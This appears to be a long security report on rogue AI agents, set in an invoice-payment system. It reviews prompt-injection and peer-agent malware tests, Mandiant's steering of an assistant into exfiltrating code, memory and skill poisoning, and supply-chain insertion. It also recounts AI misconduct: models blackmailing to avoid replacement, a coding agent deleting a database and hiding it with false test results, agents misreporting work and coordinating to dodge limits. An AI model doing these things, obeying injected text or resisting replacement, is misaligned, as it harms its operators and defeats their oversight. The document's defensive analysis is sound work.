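The person who first notices the payment will rarely know which row applies. For an agent inside the system, the first steps are always to suspend its credentials and save its state. Snyk recommends saving the text the model was working from, its recent tool calls, its memory and a record of which other agents depend on it. Restarting the agent before saving its state could erase the injected text, which is evidence that would help distinguish a takeover from a fault.

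The company can then run a copy of the agent in isolation with an empty memory and the same task. If the false payment does not recur, the text missing from the copy's memory is the most likely cause. If it does recur, the cause is more likely the agent's instructions, model, tools or target. One run proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

This test cannot show who is to blame for a fresh copy that misbehaves. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who publishes a helpful-looking agent, chooses a model that is easy to mislead and writes standing instructions that play down security. As with a tax tool whose own developer hid code in it, comparing the installed copy with the published one would show no difference. OWASP notes that no cryptographic method yet exists to attest to a language model's integrity,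 and instead recommends controlled hosting, regular adversarial testing and monitoring of inputs and outputs.

An unintended goal produces a pattern of behaviour. One of OWASP's examples is a trading agent that puts its profit target above the rules and makes unauthorised trades. Its operator has to change what the agent is rewarded or instructed to achieve, and require a person to approve risky trades in the meantime. Searching the agent's memory for an attacker's text would not help, because the agent's own goal led to the trades.

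A fault can do as much damage as an attack. Snyk cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. No attacker was involved. A deployment error had left one server running dormant code from 2003, and every trade it made was technically valid. The system contained no language model, but an agent that did the same would be rogue under the behavioural definition because nobody had assigned it those trades. An agent that miscalculates the tax on an assigned invoice is not rogue, because it is doing its own job, though badly. If every such mistake counted as rogue, the term would be too broad to be useful.

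The impostor is not a rogue agent under the behavioural definition, because it is outside the system. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description so that other agents will send it privileged instructions. OWASP sometimes calls such impostors rogue agents, though the distinction matters because suspending the real agent would stop legitimate payments and leave the impostor free to continue. If the attacker instead installs a program inside the system with working credentials, as with the shadow agent, that program belongs in the second row of the table.

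### Hard cases

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database with no attacker involved. OWASP's two accounts agree on the deletion but differ on what led to it. According to the taxonomy, the agent hallucinated a fake database, then deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos writes that it hallucinated a maintenance task and afterwards gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Both accounts are brief summaries, so they are weak evidence about the agent's reasoning.

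OWASP also classifies the incident in two ways. The announcement of the top ten gives it as the example of a rogue agent, whereas the taxonomy lists it under supply-chain attacks. The taxonomy's explanation does not support the supply-chain label, because it describes no harmful component that someone inserted. It attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production environments, tools that ran without isolation, and prompts that the system executed without validation.

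The taxonomy's other entries don't fit much better. It defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised, and this agent was apparently neither. It attributes misaligned agents' behaviour to "advanced reasoning capabilities" rather than random error, which seems to exclude a deletion that began with a hallucination. Yet the false test results look more like deception than random error. Anyone using these entries would have to determine what caused the agent's output before classifying the incident.

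Under the behavioural definition, the agent was rogue if nobody had assigned it the deletion, and both accounts imply that nobody had. It may well have had technical permission, as the finance clerk did when she approved a false invoice. The remedies do not depend on the agent's motives either: keeping test agents away from live data, requiring a person to confirm deletions, and checking results against records the agent cannot write to.

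A less dramatic case is an agent that stays within its role but overstates its success. Suppose the intake agent's job is to match each invoice to a delivery record, and it tells the orchestrator that it has matched all 50 when it has checked only 30. It has not accessed anything forbidden, and reporting is part of its job, but the orchestrator then sends 20 unchecked invoices for payment.

Whether this is rogue conduct seems to depend on whether the agent's false statement was deliberate or a mistake, and the company may never find out which. The company can avoid the question by defining the agent's assignment more precisely. If the intake agent may mark an invoice as matched only after the action log records a search of the deliveries, then marking the other 20 exceeds its authority, whether or not it meant to deceive. The orchestrator can also check the log for itself. However, small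 slips now count as rogue conduct, so the company also has to grade incidents by their consequences.

A system can do harm even when every agent follows its instructions. Suppose a company requires a person to approve any invoice above €10,000, and a supplier splits a €27,000 bill into three invoices of €9,000. The intake agent reads them correctly, the orchestrator finds each one below the limit, and the payments agent pays all three. No agent acted outside its purpose or authority, so none is rogue. The company should apply the limit to the total owed to each supplier, since suspending an agent would not fix the approval rule.

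Sotiropoulos describes a similar chain in a system of agents that defends a network. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The downstream agents accept the alert and follow their standing procedures, isolating parts of the network and shutting down services. At most one agent made an error, and only within its own job. OWASP's top ten has a separate entry for such cascading failures. Snyk distinguishes a cascade, in which agents correctly process bad data, from a rogue agent, which spreads a changed interpretation of the task. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because the agents downstream of Indexer also receive what looks to them like ordinary data.

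Agents can be rogue as a group even when each one complies with the rules on its own. For example, if agents agree among themselves to split a payment to avoid a limit, they are coordinating for a purpose that nobody assigned. That agreement breaks the rules even if each payment is within them. The evidence would be in the agents' messages to each other, so a company that logs only payments would miss it.

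### How one agent affects the others

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command from a person or a document will run it for another agent. The command decoded and started malware that gave the attacker remote control of a virtual machine. The team delivered it in three ways:

- In direct injection, the attacker typed the prompt to an agent that could run commands in a terminal.
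- In the poisoned-document test, an ordinary user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document with the prompt hidden in tiny white text on a white background.
- In the peer test, the first agent retrieved the document but had no terminal. It passed the command to a second agent, which had one and whose job was to carry out the first agent's instructions.

The team made six prompts by combining three versions of the command with two persuasive messages, and ran each prompt up to three times. It counted a model as vulnerable if the malware started at least once.

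| Test | Vulnerable models, out of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 | 94.4% |
| Poisoned document | 15 | 83.3% |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 | 100% |

Llama 4 resisted both direct injection and the poisoned document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. All three ran the malware when the request came from a peer agent. In the document and peer tests, the user got a correct answer every time the attack worked, so the answer would not have revealed the attack. Under direct injection, five models ran the command even though they had recognised it as malicious.

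In the current version of the study, the results for peer requests and direct injection differ by a single model. Some secondary accounts instead give 82.4% for peer requests and 41.2% for direct injection. The study counts a model as vulnerable if one of up to 18 attempts succeeds, which raises every figure and makes the tests harder to compare. The success rates for individual prompts are more informative. The best prompt in the peer test succeeded every time, while the best in the poisoned-document test succeeded 77.8% of the time.

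Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their design does not isolate trust because the wording of the request changed along with the sender. In the direct test, the command came with a message, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew, that may have looked suspicious. In the peer test, the first agent passed on the bare command, and the second agent had standing instructions to execute what it received. Separating these explanations would require a person to send the same bare command to the same agent.

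The result also depended on the tools. The team repeated the tests on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool meant only for checking whether a machine responds on the network. Direct injection and the poisoned document still worked, because the models added the attacker's command after the network address. The peer attack failed on all three models because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest, so adding that agent made the system safer. The second agent gave no protection when the team switched to a file-search program that has an option for running commands, where the peer attack succeeded again.

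All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often newer models would comply. The weakness in the design, that the second agent's job was to execute the first agent's instructions, is likely to last longer. The second agent installed the malware, but it was carrying out its assignment, so only the first agent was rogue by the behavioural definition. Replacing the second agent's model might help, but the company would do better to narrow that agent's assignment and tools.

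*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a test of such defences on a six-agent system, using 14 kinds of injection: three through user input, four through tool output, four through messages between agents and three through the orchestrator. Even with protective instructions in their prompts, four of the six agents went beyond their permitted scope in at least one test. Injection through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts.

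Four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Cleaning each agent's input and output text reduced injection through tools by 78%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated privilege escalation. Monitoring for unusual message patterns caught 84% of attempts to spread an injection through the orchestrator. Signing messages and tracking the source of their content reduced injection between agents by 91%.

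These figures come from one system, and the 91% covers two measures that address different threats. A signature can expose an impostor, but not a real agent that has been taken over and signs with its own valid key. Tracking the origin of the content can help in that case. If the intake agent asks for a change of bank details, the records agent could see that the request began in a stranger's invoice and refuse to act on it without a person's approval.

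## Insider actions by people and by agents

Knowing where a request came from protects the records agent against a stranger's invoice. It helps little when the request comes from a finance clerk, because the company gave her a login to make such requests. Most of what researchers know about insiders comes from studying human employees, and only some of it applies to agents.

### Who counts as an insider

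James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consulting report on using a computer's records to find misuse, classifies attackers by whether they are allowed to use the computer and whether they are allowed to use the particular data or program. Someone who is not allowed to use the computer commits external penetration, even if they work in the building. Someone who is allowed to use the computer but not the data or program commits internal penetration. Someone who is allowed to use both, and misuses them, commits misfeasance.

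The report then describes three kinds of user who are already past the outer barrier, starting with the easiest to detect:

- The masquerader logs in as someone else. The computer cannot tell the two apart, but the masquerader's activity comes on top of the real user's own, so it may show up at odd hours or in unusual amounts.
- The legitimate user misuses access that belongs to them. Later teaching material, such as Hofstra University's *Three Classes of Intruders*, calls this person a misfeasor. There may be no extra activity to find, and the report concedes that no method would catch small misuses such as printing Snoopy calendars.
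- The clandestine user has or can seize supervisory control of the machine, and so can work below the level at which it keeps records, or stop it from recording.

Hofstra University's version classes the masquerader as an outsider, while the 1980 report treats anyone with a working login as internal. Since an insider action requires access that the operator legitimately gave, a thief with the clerk's password is not an insider. The company can stop the thief by changing the password, but that would not stop a dishonest clerk.

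Later definitions also start from authorised access. One of the most widely used comes from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) describes the threat as someone who "has or had authorized access" using it, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could harm the organisation. The word "had" covers former employees whose logins still work. A retired agent poses the same problem if nobody has revoked its credentials. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also includes people who have only knowledge of an organisation's resources.

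All these definitions divide people into insiders and everyone else. Bishop and Gates (2008), in *Defining the Insider Threat*, argue that being an insider is a matter of degree and depends on the resource. If the concern is printed documents leaving a building, a janitor is an insider and an employee who works from home is not. They propose, but do not test, that an organisation rank bundles of access by the damage each could do and watch the people who hold the highest-ranked ones.

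In the purchasing system, the payments agent is the strongest insider with respect to the bank account, and the records agent is the strongest with respect to suppliers' details. Neither has all of the other's access, so the company has to decide which could do more damage. It may well be the records agent, since it determines where the money goes without using the bank account. Bishop and Gates also warn that job descriptions understate access. For example, all four agents can read and write the shared memory, whatever their roles.

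### Malicious, negligent and deceived insiders

An insider can cause harm without meaning to. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, a US association for the intelligence industry, lists sabotage, theft and fraud separately from unintentional threats. A team can deal with unintentional threats more easily if it also separates insiders who were careless from those who were deceived, because the remedies differ.

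| Insider | A finance clerk | Closest case in an agent | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Approves a false invoice of her own | Pursues a goal the company did not set | Less access and a second approver |
| Negligent | Approves 200 invoices without opening them | Repeats a costly action in a loop | Limits on volume and spending |
| Deceived | Believes a forged letter about a supplier's new account | Follows an instruction hidden in an invoice | Confirmation from the supplier on a known number |

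An agent has already caused harm much as a negligent insider would. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an accounting agent that, with no attacker involved, entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The agent also disrupted business transactions.

The malicious row is the disputed one for agents, because nobody can easily establish what an agent intends. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum written mainly at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that the US government's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent can therefore meet the substance of the definition without having a motive. However, most of the official texts refer to "a person" or "personnel", and the memorandum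 concludes that existing insider programmes may not cover AI models at all.

### Why checks at a trust boundary miss insiders

Some insider actions cross no trust boundary. Suppose the technician who maintains the supplier register changes an account number directly in the database file. The change bypasses the orchestrator and the records agent, so their checks don't run. James P. Anderson Co. described the same weakness in 1980, when programmers could often reach database files directly and leave no trace in the application's own logs. The records agent could also change the account number, through the only flow in the system that stays inside one boundary.

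The false number later crosses a boundary in a genuine message from the records agent. The message therefore passes a check on its sender, and the payments agent sends the money to the wrong account.

Other insiders cross a boundary with permission, as the clerk does when she approves a false invoice within her limit. Bishop and Gates distinguish such acts, which use legitimate access to break the organisation's policy, from those in which an insider obtains access that the rules forbid. Access controls can stop the clerk from raising her own limit, but to stop a false approval within it, the company needs to compare the invoice with something she does not control, such as the warehouse's delivery records.

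### A person who misuses the agents they administer

Before the company had agents, one employee might have entered invoices, another kept the suppliers' details and a third made the payments. An employee who wanted to steal would have needed accomplices or a lot of luck. The agents divide the work in the same way, but this gives no protection if one administrator can edit all their instructions.

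An administrator who can change the agents' instructions could steal in four steps. First, she tells the intake agent to accept invoices from a certain supplier without a delivery record. Second, she tells the records agent to register an account for that supplier on her word alone. Third, she has the orchestrator treat the invoice as approved, and the payments agent pays it. Finally, she restores the original instructions. The action log contains ordinary actions, each consistent with the agent's instructions at the time, and replacing the agents would leave her in place.

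The evidence is in the history of the instructions, so the company should keep that history where the administrator cannot edit it and require a second person to approve each change. Agents also need their own identities. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that Nitin Pillai of the security vendor Appgate warned against letting agents inherit a user's credentials. If the orchestrator acts under the administrator's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them did what.

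Administrators can also do harm by withholding access. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. Similarly, an administrator who locked colleagues out of the orchestrator could stop every payment.

### An agent that misuses its own access

Suppose the company's policy is to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, and the records agent has a target of completing every change within a day. On a busy afternoon, the agent marks six changes as confirmed although nobody has made the calls. It has permission to write to the register, and no outsider has told it to skip the calls. If one of the six requests is fraudulent, a criminal receives the supplier's payments without having to deceive a person.

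The best-known evidence that models may misuse access without an attacker's instruction is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic had already found that its model Claude Opus 4 would often try to blackmail an engineer in a test, threatening to reveal the engineer's affair if a plan to replace the model went ahead. The study extended such tests to 16 models. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic reports that models from all developers "resorted to malicious insider behaviors" in at least some cases, including blackmailing officials and leaking sensitive information to competitors.

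Later researchers have reused the blackmail scenario. In *Thought Branches* (2025), for example, the model plays Alex, an AI system at a fictional consulting firm. The firm's emails contain a plan to decommission Alex and compromising information about the chief technology officer responsible for the plan. The prompt includes a secret scratchpad for planning and a promise that no one else will see what Alex writes there.

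How a researcher counts the outcomes also matters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) sorts responses into five classes:

- blackmail, including an implied threat
- other coercion, such as sabotage or leaking to competitors
- carrying on with the job without coercion
- refusing to engage with the scenario
- reporting concerns through legitimate channels.

The classifier labels only the model's actions, not its private reasoning. This is the right choice for a threat model because the harm to the company comes from the email the agent sends. Separating blackmail from other coercion is also useful, because otherwise a model that switched from blackmailing people to leaking documents would look safer than it was.

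The misconduct Anthropic found occurred when it was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or achieve its goals. Real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. The scenario also places a secret and a threat side by side in a small collection of emails, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might treat them as a plot to complete. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) themselves call the dilemmas fictional in *Teaching Claude Why*, a later account of their work on the problem. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that behaviour in a controlled adversarial test may not carry over to deployment.

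The results therefore show that models could do this, but they provide very little evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would. They still belong in a threat model because an outsider who can send mail to an agent could reproduce the artificial set-up with forged messages about a replacement and a scandal.

Newer models do much better on the original test. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on its agentic misalignment evaluation and no longer blackmail anyone in testing. Anthropic trained and scored these models itself, and it still considers the problem unsolved.

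Anthropic's own research gives a good reason for that caution. *Teaching Claude Why*, its companion to Kutasov's post of the same title, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenes of temptation. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models did. Training on material in which the model did not face the dilemma itself produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data. A model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment. A low blackmail rate can thus mean that a model has learned to behave well in general, or only in scenes like the test.

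A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. It describes four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These case studies are better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are. Assisting fraud is the most troubling for the purchasing company, because an administrator who wants to steal would have an agent willing to help.

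### An outsider who steers an agent that has access

An outsider who cannot get into a system may be able to persuade an agent already inside it. Help Net Security's article summarising Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) describes how Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tested this. The target was an internal AI assistant that managed an organisation's code repositories and the automated systems that test and release its software.

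Mandiant's testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it an access token, which works like a password, for a repository they controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub. The organisation had approved GitHub as a destination, so its controls allowed the connection. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and sent them to the testers' account.

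The controls confirmed that the assistant had permission to read the repositories and that GitHub was an approved site, but none checked whose GitHub account would receive the code. The purchasing system has a similar gap, because the payments agent has to connect to the bank, and through the bank it can pay almost any account in the world.

A supplier could exploit this gap by emailing the intake agent. In the email, the supplier claims that a test of the payment system has been authorised and asks for €1 to be sent to a new account, followed by the payment for the next real invoice. If the intake agent passes this on as a legitimate instruction and the orchestrator accepts it, the records agent registers the account and the payments agent pays it. The supplier has no login to any part of the system. The company could block the attack by refusing any payment to an account that a member of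 staff has not confirmed with the supplier.

The published account of Mandiant's test does not name the model, give the number of attempts or explain how the testers reached the assistant. They may have needed a foothold first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (2026) quotes Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, describing other tests in which his teams tricked their way in and then had the AI "do the rest", including data theft. In those tests, the attacker began as a masquerader and then steered an agent whose access was genuine.

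Steering can also continue after the conversation ends. In the March 2026 edition of its report, Mandiant describes a flaw that let testers plant a prompt in another user's profile by changing a user number. The agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. A company that investigated only the latest session might have missed the cause.

To the company, a steered agent looks very much like a deceived employee. To investigate, the company can ask an employee who telephoned and what they said, but with an agent it depends on having kept the text the agent read.

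### How far agents resemble human insiders

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy "precise". Both descriptions are close to the truth about what agents can access. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built there by military staff may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

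Agents also acquire an insider's knowledge. After a month of invoices, the purchasing agents' shared memory might show which suppliers the staff never query and how large a bill has to be before a person looks at it. An outsider would need luck or an informant to learn that. An agent that misuses its access also does so through the tools and connections it uses for its work. Legitimate users who misused their access were hard to find in the records of 1980 for the same reason.

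The analogy is weaker on motive. Investigators of a human insider can look for debts, grievances or contact with a rival, but an agent has no obvious equivalents, and anything it says about its reasons is only more output from the model under suspicion. The survey describes an "agentic insider" as an agent that learned a slightly wrong goal in training, passes every test and misbehaves only in deployment. Its conclusion that no test before deployment can detect such an agent is true by definition, since an agent that failed a test would not fit the description. The blackmail experiments found misconduct before deployment, so testing is worth doing even though a pass proves little.

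Deterrence is even harder to apply to an agent, which lacks the salary, reputation and freedom that a clerk risks by stealing. The closest threat to dismissal is replacement, and in the blackmail scenario that threat triggers the misconduct. This single staged scenario is weak evidence that threats worsen agents' behaviour, but there is no comparable evidence here that threats improve it.

Agents also come in identical copies, which weakens any safeguard that relies on independent judgement. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a false invoice with probability p. If r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same invoice is p² + r·p(1 − p). With p at 10%, both reviewers miss an average of 10 in 1,000 false invoices if their misses are independent (r = 0), and 100 if they always miss the same ones (r = 1).

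| Relation between the reviewers | Correlation r | Invoices that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 |
| Partly alike | 0.5 | 55 |
| Always miss the same invoices | 1 | 100 |

If two copies of one model always fail on the same invoices, the second copy adds no protection. Random variation in the model's answers would make their failures coincide somewhat less often, but an attacker who has found wording that fools the model would make them coincide more often again.

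Finally, a single message can change an agent's behaviour, as Mandiant's testers showed. People fall for false stories too, though a suspicious clerk can walk over to a colleague's desk and ask. This difference partly favours the company, which can restore an agent to an earlier state, run a copy in isolation and try a thousand false stories on it. Anthropic's retraining also shows that a developer can alter the conduct of a whole model family. No employer can do any of this with a clerk. "Functionally indistinguishable" therefore describes the access that agents and human insiders have and the damage they could do, but not the means of controlling them.

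### Which insider-risk measures carry over

Least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its work requires, carries over best from people to agents because it works regardless of motive. An intake agent that can open only the invoice mailbox will not come across emails about someone's affair. Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio, whom MeriTalk also quotes, advises agencies to enforce such limits in the network rather than rely on instructions to an AI. Another speaker at the same event recommended temporary permissions for specific tasks. The payments agent, for example, could receive a credential that expires after one approved payment. Least privilege cannot stop the records agent from misusing the register, because the agent needs access to it for its work.

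Separation of duties addresses some of the remaining risk by dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. When agents do the job, the company has to separate their administrators as well as the agents themselves. Someone who can edit the records agent's instructions should not be able to edit the payments agent's.

Two-party approval also works for agents if the second party is likely to make different mistakes from the first. A person is the safest second approver for large payments and new accounts, unless the company asks them to approve hundreds of items a day and so turns them into a negligent insider. A model from another developer may help with other approvals, but it is no guarantee, since the 2025 study found misconduct in models from every developer it tested.

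Logging can be used for agents as well as people, with two changes. In the purchasing system, each agent writes its own entries in the action log, so an agent that misbehaves might leave something out. James P. Anderson Co. recommended independent records for each major component, because an intruder would then have to suppress all of them. The company that runs the purchasing system already has one such record, its bank statement, which it can compare with the log every day.

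Monitoring agents also requires looking for different patterns. The 1980 report relied partly on each user's normal hours, but noted that this fails for someone who works at any time on any day, as an agent may. Mandiant suggests watching for illogical sequences of tool use, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. Such a rule might have caught the repository assistant when it copied internal code and then sent it to an unfamiliar account. Agents can also act faster than people can respond. The runaway accounting agent averaged more than four calls a second, so the bill would have grown considerably by the time a person had read an alert. An automatic spending limit would have acted sooner, at the risk of sometimes stopping legitimate work.

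Vetting carries over only partly from people to agents. Governments clear people before giving them access to secrets and then keep their clearance under review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the conditions where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even when testing and monitoring fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect result on one test did not predict its conduct elsewhere, which supports adding such controls. The company would also have to repeat the tests after any change to an agent's model, instructions or tools, since each of these can change its behaviour.

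Measures that depend on a person's feelings or prospects do not carry over to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues mention the practice of approaching employees who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, but none of the three measures they propose for AI resembles it. A supervisor can ask a resentful clerk what is wrong and perhaps settle the grievance. Disciplining or dismissing an agent means changing its instructions, retraining its model or revoking its credentials, and the company has to do this for every copy.

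## Supply-chain insertion in agent systems

A company gives access both to people it hires, such as a finance clerk, and to tools it installs, such as a tax tool. Supply-chain insertion exploits the company's trust in its tools by placing a harmful component in something the operator obtains from others.

### The adoption test

A modeller can distinguish an insertion from similar attacks by asking whether the operator adopted the harmful component as part of the system, meaning that they chose to run it or rely on it in normal work. Accepting updates automatically also counts as adoption, because the operator chose that setting.

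A dependency (software that another program needs to run) with an accidental flaw passes this test, but it is not an insertion because nobody planted the flaw. If the dependency's author forgot to check the length of an input, an attacker still has to find the mistake and reach the vulnerable code.

Companies should install fixes for known flaws immediately, but wait a few days before installing other new releases so that others have time to notice planted code. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python, recommends this delay. It also recommends scanning for known flaws so that security fixes do not have to wait.

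Data poisoning, the corruption of data that a model learns from or looks up, is sometimes an insertion. If a company downloads a model that an attacker corrupted through its training data, it has adopted a harmful component. A supplier that sends inflated invoices until the company's agents treat high prices as normal is also poisoning data, but this is not insertion, because the company received the invoices as claims to check, not as parts of its system.

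Prompt injection through a web page does not meet the test for supply-chain insertion because the operator never chose the page. The same injected text in the tax tool's description would be an insertion, and the company could respond by removing the tool. Since it cannot remove the web, it has to limit what the agent does with text from strangers.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also separates a compromise's entry point from its effects, recording the boundary it enters through, the part it affects and the security property it violates. The scheme does not record the order of events, which matters for supply-chain insertions because months can pass between entry and effect.

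### Seven places to insert a component

| Component | Who could insert something | When it takes effect | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model weights | A contributor to the data, the model's developer, or someone who republishes an altered copy | When the input contains a trigger | Comparison with the publisher's file; tests, which may miss the trigger |
| Software packages | A maintainer, a thief with the maintainer's credentials, or the author of a lookalike | At installation, or when a program loads the package | Fixed versions, signatures, scans |
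| Tool descriptions and MCP servers | The tool's developer or whoever runs the server | When the agent reads the description | Comparison with the approved text |
| Downloadable skills | Anyone with an account at the registry | When the agent follows the instructions | Scans and human reading |
| Prompt templates | The author, or anyone who can edit a shared collection | Each time a program builds a prompt | Review of every change |
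| Descriptions of outside agents | The other agent's operator, or an impostor | When the orchestrator chooses an agent for a task | Proof of who published the description; trial tasks |
| Stored memory | The supplier of ready-made notes, or anyone whose text an agent saves | When an agent retrieves the entry | A record of each entry's origin |

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the hardest component to inspect because nobody can read them like code. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which openly published weights contain a hidden ability to send coded messages to other agents based on the same model. Companies that run openly published models may also know little about the data and code used to train them, according to Help Net Security's summary of Mandiant's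 research.

*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful skills for testing detectors, reports that malicious packages usually run at installation or when a program loads them, but a program that never loads the package may be safe. In May 2026, attackers published harmful versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI, one of them for the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026), whose program connects applications to many language models, said its software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that package.

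A tool description can affect an agent that never calls the tool, because the agent reads the descriptions of all its tools to choose between them. Suppose the payments agent also has a currency converter. The converter's description could include an instruction about where to send payments, and the agent might follow it while paying a domestic invoice.

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with program files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SoK* (2026), an overview of skills, describes a danger in agents that write their own. If such an agent uses a harmful skill as a template, it may copy the harm into the skills it writes next.

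Prompt templates, which are standing instructions with gaps for the details of a task, allow an attack that is harder to detect. An attacker could delete the sentence "ask a person before paying a new account". A scanner that looks for malicious text would pass the altered template because it contains none. A reviewer would have to compare it with the earlier version to find the deletion.

The company can examine only an outside agent's A2A card, and the agent's operator could replace the underlying model or tools without changing the card.

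Stored memory is the hardest of these to classify. If the company loads a consultant's notes on how to treat each supplier, it has adopted the notes, and a harmful entry in them is an insertion. If the intake agent saves a harmful sentence from a stranger's invoice, the company has adopted the memory but not the sentence, so the attack is a prompt injection with a delayed effect. In either case, the agent that later reads the memory receives only text, so every entry needs a record of its source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an attack called MINJA that planted entries with 98.2% success, although the attacker could only send queries.

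### Components that change after approval

A review at installation covers only the version that existed then. Many parts of an agent system arrive later, when the agent connects to a tool server, loads a skill or delegates a task.

Suppose the company's developer reads the tax tool's code and its description in January and approves both. The code fetches the description from the tool author's website each time it starts. In March, the author adds a sentence telling the payments agent to use a different account for foreign suppliers. The code on the company's server has not changed, so comparing it with the January copy shows no difference. The payments agent reads the new sentence the next time it connects.

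Attackers used a similar gap in March 2026 against Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub's automated build service and select a version of the add-on by its tag, a label that its owners can move to different code. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers moved 75 of the add-on's 76 tags to malicious code. Projects that had approved one of those versions then ran the attackers' code. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* notes that the release information showed no change.

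A version number may not identify a fixed set of files. Until July 2026, PyPI let projects add files to old releases at any time, so an attacker with stolen credentials could have added malicious files to a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted by Willison, writes that, to PyPI's knowledge, nobody had yet used this method.

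The company can keep a copy of every description, template and skill it approves, compare the current text with that copy each time the system starts, and require a new approval for any difference. This works less well for a tool or agent that someone else runs, because the company can compare the description but not the program behind it. In that case, it has to rely on limiting what it sends and checking what comes back.

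A compromised component can also cause harm later without changing. *A Systematic Survey* found no published defence against attacks on an agent's suppliers and connected services when the harm comes in a later session or waits for a trigger. One person classified the survey's 116 papers. The search excluded most company advisories, so the finding is better evidence about academic research than about what companies do.

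### From Thompson's compiler to xz Utils

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes the basic problem. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He then made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new compiler, and removed them from the source code, so anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Model weights present the same difficulty, since the harm may be in the weights themselves and not in anything a reviewer can read.

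*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Piergiorgio Ladisa and colleagues, 2023) presents a tree of 107 ways to insert harmful code, with three main branches. An attacker can publish a new package, give a package a name that people confuse with a legitimate one, or subvert a package that people already use. The taxonomy covers software packages, but the three branches also suit skills and tools.

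The best-known case of the third kind is the back door in xz Utils, a set of compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in 2021. Other accounts, which were probably part of the scheme, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door about five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

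The xz case counts as both an insider action and a supply-chain insertion, because Jia Tan was an insider to the project, which had given him the right to publish, but an outside supplier to the companies that used xz. The campaign took more than two years of work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest that AI-generated messages could make such campaigns against maintainers possible on a mass scale.

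### Malicious OpenClaw skills

Inserting a harmful skill took far less effort. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the agent program OpenClaw, let anyone with an account more than a week old publish a skill by uploading a single file of instructions. It did not verify publishers' identities, so nobody could tell the attackers' accounts from those of honest newcomers (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). At launch, the registry also had no automatic scanning or signed records of where skills came from.

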